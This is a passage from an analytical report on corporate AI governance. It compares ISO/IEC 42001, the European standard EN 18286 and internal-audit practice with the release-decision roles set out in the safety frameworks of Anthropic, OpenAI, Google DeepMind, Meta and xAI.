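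ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization runs its AI work, while the Act also needs standards that address the risks of each product. The researchers still thought that some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 were relevant and that a new European standard could refer to them.

Their paper does not necessarily represent the European Commission's official position, but the Commission's *General FAQ* also concludes that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires. For that reason, the Commission asked for a new standard.

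According to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the European standards committee had already declined to develop two other important standards jointly with ISO and IEC because of the "specificities of the European context". It also approved work on its own quality management standard, known as prEN 18286 while it was a draft.

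BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) gives a more detailed comparison and finds nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that matches the Act's requirements for a compliance strategy, for reporting serious incidents or for communicating with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 has data controls, but they are optional. BSI sells standards and certification, so it benefits if companies decide they need both ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286. Its point about optional controls is still correct, and such controls are a serious problem for a company that must show it meets a legal duty.

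ELOT's *prEN 18286*, the Greek standards body's page on the draft standard, describes an annex that maps the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could use the annex to work out what else the draft requires.

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the final version, EN 18286, was approved in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard became applicable on October 14, after the Commission published a decision in the Official Journal. Following EN 18286 should therefore bring a presumption of conformity, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not.

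None of this settles whether ISO/IEC 42001 suits frontier developers, because the Commission's request for standards excludes the Act's duties for general-purpose models, as the JRC researchers note. If OpenAI sold a high-risk system for screening job applicants, EN 18286 could help it with that product, but not with its duties for the underlying model, which the EU code covers. The JRC's reasons are still relevant because a frontier developer's model can also harm people who have nothing to do with the company's objectives.

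### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett's 2023 paper argues that frontier developers should adopt an established practice, internal audit as the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) defines it. Not every check by a company's own staff meets that definition.

His argument starts with outside directors, who work part-time and rely on executives for information. The executives may tell directors what they want to hear. In his division of work, the chief risk officer reports how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit reports how far the board can trust that assessment. For example, if the risk officer told the developer's board that the new model was unlikely to help criminals, the head of audit might add that the team had tested it for only two days.

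Schuett describes three ways internal auditors could help, the first of which is to find weak practices. A developer's tests may omit an important capability, and laboratory results may not predict what happens outside the laboratory. The people running the tests may also have built the model and want to release it. Pausing a project is so expensive that the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, challenge biased readings of the results, and check whether the company follows its own safety framework.

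Some of this work is closer to the second line. An auditor could stay independent by reviewing a sample of the discussions of test results afterwards instead of joining them, though she would then be too late to change some decisions.

The second benefit is a better-informed board. Schuett cites November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly in part because they felt he had withheld important information. Altman returned, and some of the directors resigned. The case shows that disputes about information can have serious consequences, but Schuett admits that it is hard to tell whether internal auditors would have changed anything.

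The third is to give employees somewhere to take their concerns. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous could talk to an auditor who does not report to her boss. The auditor could then inform the board without making sensitive details public. As Schuett acknowledges, this is not a typical job for internal auditors.

He also concedes three limits:

- **Friction:** Auditors take up the time of senior staff and may delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks that internal audit might have added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay could be in the company's own interest as well as society's, since Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration.
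- **Capture:** Senior managers can find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Schuett therefore wants outside auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards as well.
- **Ability:** The benefits depend on the people who do the auditing, and few candidates know both auditing and AI. He suggests that developers train auditors in AI and also train AI governance experts in auditing.

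Training AI experts as auditors, the remedy for the third limit, could make the second worse. The experts a developer can most easily train already work there, and some would end up auditing their friends or former managers. Hiring from other developers would help, but the field is so small that the new hires might know the same people.

Schuett shows that the limits of internal audit are not reasons to do without it. It is less certain that the benefits would be large, because he had no example of a frontier developer trying it. He wrote that none seemed to have an internal audit function. That description fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than Google DeepMind, because his 2022 paper had reported that the big technology companies, including DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, all seemed to have one.

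He also reads the NIST framework generously when he thinks that GOVERN 1.5, an outcome about planning periodic reviews of risk management, seems to describe the role of internal audit. The wording he quotes requires only clear responsibilities and a schedule, so a developer could achieve the outcome by having its head of research review her own department every year.

### Unsuitable, insufficient or incomplete?

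The European Commission and the JRC researchers judge a general standard, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable, but only as the basis for the quality management system that the AI Act requires of companies with high-risk systems. None of the research discussed here concludes that the general documents are useless to frontier developers.

Schuett thinks established governance is suitable but insufficient. He wants developers to set up internal audit now, calling it an "obvious first step", and expects that governments will eventually have to regulate them. He thinks the law might require internal audit, since developers should not be able to "grade their own homework".

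Ziosi, Campos and their colleagues come closer to a third view, that the general approach is suitable once it is supplemented. They want standards to include material specific to frontier AI, such as limits linked to the likelihood and severity of harm. Barrett's group implies much the same by writing a profile. Schuett would add laws and outside checks around existing practices, while both groups would also rewrite the guidance that developers follow.

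Schuett's verdict seems right for roles, and the third verdict seems right for the criteria that people in those roles apply. A developer could have its head of audit report to the board and keep its chief risk officer independent of the research department this month, without a new standard. But the risk officer will find it hard to block a release, and the auditor to criticize one, until somebody has decided how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

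## How do frontier developers use these standards?

Frontier developers use the general standards mainly to reassure business customers and as background to their own safety policies. Anthropic and Microsoft hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. In the document it wrote for California's SB 53 and the EU code, OpenAI names both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework but does not set out the roles that either describes. In the 2025 versions of their safety policies, none of five leading developers gave internal auditors the job of checking decisions to release a model.

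### Who holds a certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on January 13, 2025, calling itself one of the first frontier laboratories to get one. Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certificate. It is "for our AI management system", but the announcement does not specify which departments or activities the system includes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) does not give the scope either.

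Anthropic's other statements give mixed evidence about the certificate's scope. A help page lists the certificate among the credentials for Anthropic's commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface through which other companies build on its models, which suggests that the scope centres on products. But the announcement also mentions policies for designing and developing AI systems, and testing to verify that they behave as intended, so the scope probably includes some development work. It may or may not include the teams that train new models and test them for dangerous capabilities.

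Microsoft's certificates cover particular products. The certification body Mastermind issued one for Azure AI Foundry Models, which supplies AI models to customers, and Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff. Another covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, the assistants in Microsoft's office software. Microsoft says this second certificate confirms that an independent party validated how the company manages risk in the "continuous development, deployment, and operation" of these assistants.

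"Development" here means development of the assistants. Microsoft built Copilot partly on OpenAI's models, so an auditor could ask how Microsoft checks a new OpenAI model before adding it to Copilot, but would have no authority to ask who at OpenAI approved the model's release.

OpenAI probably does not hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, though the evidence conflicts. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on July 28, shows which of its products various security and privacy audits cover, and does not list ISO/IEC 42001 among those audits. On November 9, OpenAI's *Trust Portal* listed four ISO certifications, all for security or privacy.

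Two websites that track suppliers' certificates conflict on whether OpenAI has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. EFROS reported that it had none as of May 2026, while StackPosture's *OpenAI* page, citing the same portal, recorded one as verified on June 10. StackPosture also corrected a link that day because it led to another company's page. OpenAI's own pages are better evidence than either tracker, although they could omit a certificate that OpenAI holds.

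Google, Amazon, Meta, xAI and Mistral may hold certificates too, so Anthropic and Microsoft are not necessarily the only ones.

### What a certificate can say about a safety policy

Anthropic presents its certificate as more than a credential for customers. In its list of voluntary commitments, it says accredited certifications provide "independent validation of our risk frameworks" and relates them to the Seoul commitments, among others.

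That claim is fair if it means that outsiders have checked how Anthropic manages risk, but too strong if it means that they have approved how much risk Anthropic accepts, which the company decides for itself.

Anthropic's safety policy shows the difference. In February 2026 the company issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has outside experts grade AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) calls the new version a "walk-back" on commitments to pause and urges Anthropic to reverse it. If the policy is within the certificate's scope, auditors could check at their next visit whether the right managers had approved the change and whether staff knew about it, but they could not withdraw the certificate just because they preferred the old commitment.

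### Standards in the frameworks written for regulators

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework. OpenAI (2026) published its description on May 28 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the EU code.

OpenAI mentions the general standards in one sentence, which describes its approach as "informed by" ISO 42001, the NIST framework and frontier safety laws. OpenAI does not identify the clauses or outcomes it follows and explains little about how it incorporates the two standards, though the rest of the document may reflect their influence.

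Some of OpenAI's processes resemble ISO's. The company will assess its framework at least once every 12 months. For the EU code, if it finds it has not followed the framework, it will draft and carry out a remediation plan, much as an organization certified to ISO/IEC 42001 takes corrective action after an audit. But OpenAI does not specify who will do the assessment or whether they must be independent of the people whose work they review, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal auditors to be impartial.

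The section on responsibility makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". The section identifies which company a regulator would contact, but not the executive who owns the risk, the executive who monitors it, or anyone who gives the board assurance.

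The Irish board's influence is also uncertain. If its directors thought a model was too dangerous, they might be able to keep it off the European market. But a parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors, which makes it harder for the Irish directors to resist a decision the group's chief executive has already made. Material changes to the framework go to both the Irish directors and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

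The terms "second line", "third line" and "internal audit" do not appear in the document. OpenAI does promise "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" to ensure that its risk-management functions follow the framework, and such reviews are typical second-line work. It also refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, for more about how it governs deployment. The full safety framework that the AI Office receives may go further.

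OpenAI is much more specific about security standards. It says its security and privacy programme is "aligned with" four named ISO standards, and outside auditors examine its controls. It makes no similar claim about ISO/IEC 42001, which is another reason to doubt that it holds that certificate.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, on December 19, 2025. In its announcement, Anthropic describes how the framework handles cyberattacks, dangerous weapons, sabotage by AI, loss of control, model protection and incident response. The announcement does not mention ISO or NIST, but it is only a summary, and the framework itself may mention them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains a separate voluntary document.

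Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, cites other developers' policies and the work of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as part of the discussion that informed it. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework appears in its sections on risk management and governance. However, Google uses general risk management terms, such as "inherent risk" and "residual risk", that the IIA also uses, so it may have borrowed established methods without citing a standard.

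Google describes its governance in one paragraph. It states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", and that legal, compliance and safety reviews have procedures for escalating problems. The wording is close to Measure 8.1 of the EU code, but Google only reports that it has allocated responsibilities, without specifying who owns the risk or whether any reviewer can delay a release.

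An earlier version was more informative. Version 2.0 named three councils that could review and approve Google's plans when a model neared a dangerous level of capability, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The governance section of version 3.1 names none. The councils may still be doing the same work, and Google's reasons for the change are not public. But Google now says that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates, which could mean almost anyone senior, whereas outsiders can ask whether a named council met.

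Mistral offers even less to compare. It has signed the EU code, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) does not list it among the twelve companies with published safety policies. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged Mistral to publish a full framework and its governance structure.

### The roles developers describe for themselves

The developers' voluntary safety policies give a better picture of roles than their references to standards do. The Future of Life Institute compared policies available in autumn 2025 with the EU code's four responsibilities. Its findings for five developers were roughly these:

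| Developer | Who decides on a release? | Who advises or challenges? | What does the policy say about audits? | Who oversees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer | Security audits, and an outside review of procedures about once a year | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some directors |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group | Outside audits of security | Safety and Security Committee of the board |
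| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate" governance bodies approve response plans | AGI Safety Council reviews how the company carries out the policy | Auditing is one example of a safeguard | The same governance bodies |
| Meta | An unidentified leadership team | Research and product teams, with a wider group as needed | Nothing | The same leadership team |
| xAI | Not defined | Nobody named | Nothing | Nobody named |

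The table records developers' policies as of 2025, and they have since changed. It shows developers assigning some of the same tasks as the Three Lines Model without using its terms. The closest term is xAI's "risk owners", which resembles the model's language for the first line. These owners are responsible for reducing the risks assigned to them, but xAI named nobody to monitor them.

OpenAI separated advice from decisions more clearly than the others. Its Preparedness Team gathered the results of GPT-5's capability tests. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed them and concluded that one version, GPT-5-Thinking, had reached the "High" threshold, so OpenAI needed sufficient safeguards before deploying it. OpenAI's leadership could accept or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's committee could reverse the leadership's decision.

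If that arrangement still applied in September 2026, the board's committee could have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra even if OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch it. This partly answers the question that public accounts of the decision left open, but it does not show that the committee took part. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI could do this and still let the board's committee overrule the group, so that a mistaken objection would not block a model forever.

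Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made release decisions with the chief executive and also had to ensure that the company designed and carried out its policy well. An officer who had approved a release too early would therefore be partly responsible for noticing the mistake. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting staff report violations anonymously to the board as well as to the officer, and by sending decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

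The audits that Anthropic and OpenAI described mostly concerned security, with the main exception being an outside review of Anthropic's procedures. A security auditor might find that a model would be hard to steal but not consider whether the company was right to release it. Anthropic's security auditors also reported to management, so even their work resembled an internal audit under ISO/IEC 42001 more than a third line answering to the board.

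Anthropic has since covered outside review in more detail. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on how to select external reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews of the company's risk reports should contain. These reviews could give the board a second opinion on the company's judgments about risk, which a security audit cannot do.

According to the Future of Life Institute, other developers have been slower. It told Google to establish an executive risk officer and an independent audit, and said it was unclear which internal body could halt deployment independently of executives. It told Meta to establish ways of auditing its safety framework. It gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus, and xAI and Mistral an F.

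These grades are only a rough guide to internal roles because they also cover company structure and protection for whistleblowers. The Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and may judge companies strictly, although seven outside experts assigned the grades. Its specific recommendations are more useful here because they show that a panel with access to public documents and some companies' survey answers still could not identify everyone with the power to stop a release.

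### Can safety policies do the job instead?

The companies can reply that a certificate was never meant to control dangerous capabilities. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic uses its Responsible Scaling Policy to set out what it considers best practice, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

It is reasonable to divide the work between developers' safety policies and ISO/IEC 42001. A safety policy can define how much help with a biological weapon a model would have to give before its release should be stopped, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not. Developers also update their policies more regularly than publishers update AI risk-management standards, as Ziosi and colleagues point out.

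The same flexibility lets a company loosen its policy under pressure. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some because competitors might not pause. A management standard would not have forced them to keep those pledges, but it would have required a certified company to manage the change through whatever policies and responsibilities were in scope.

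The law does not yet provide a regular check on whether companies follow their policies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. The group favours stronger federal rules, but its description of SB 53 is fair. Illinois requires outside audits, but they do not start until 2028.

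Until then, a developer could have annual audits of a management system that leaves out release decisions, and make those decisions under a safety policy that no outsider regularly audits. It could narrow this gap by including training, safety tests and releases in the scope of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and making its safety policy part of the management system. Auditors could then ask for the records behind a release and check whether the required people had approved it. They still could not tell the developer that its threshold was too high, so outside review of the safety policy itself would also be worthwhile.

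Anthropic may already include some of this work. In its announcement, Anthropic describes the certificate as building on its Responsible Scaling Policy. This could mean that auditors examine how Anthropic follows the policy, or only that Anthropic sees both as part of the same effort.

### What private audit records could settle

Companies often keep their audit documents behind customer portals. Microsoft provides the certificate, audit report and scope statement for Microsoft 365 Copilot through its Service Trust Portal. Anthropic asks readers to request copies through its own portal, and OpenAI limits its latest report on security controls to authenticated users. One legitimate reason for restricting access is that a detailed account of a company's weaknesses could help someone attack it.

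But a public announcement of a certificate leaves out most of what would show whether it matters for frontier risk, including which controls the company excluded, what faults the auditors found, and whether they interviewed anyone who trains models. If auditors found that a developer's head of research had been approving her own team's risk assessments, the company could correct the problem and keep its certificate, and the public would see the same announcement as if the auditors had found nothing.

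Internal auditors' reports are usually even less accessible because they are written for directors and managers. Schuett reported internal audit departments at big technology companies. These departments may examine frontier risk, even though the companies' safety policies do not mention this work, or they may spend their time on financial controls and never look at a model release.

Large business customers can find this out more easily than the public, because they can ask for the scope statement and the statement of applicability before signing a contract.
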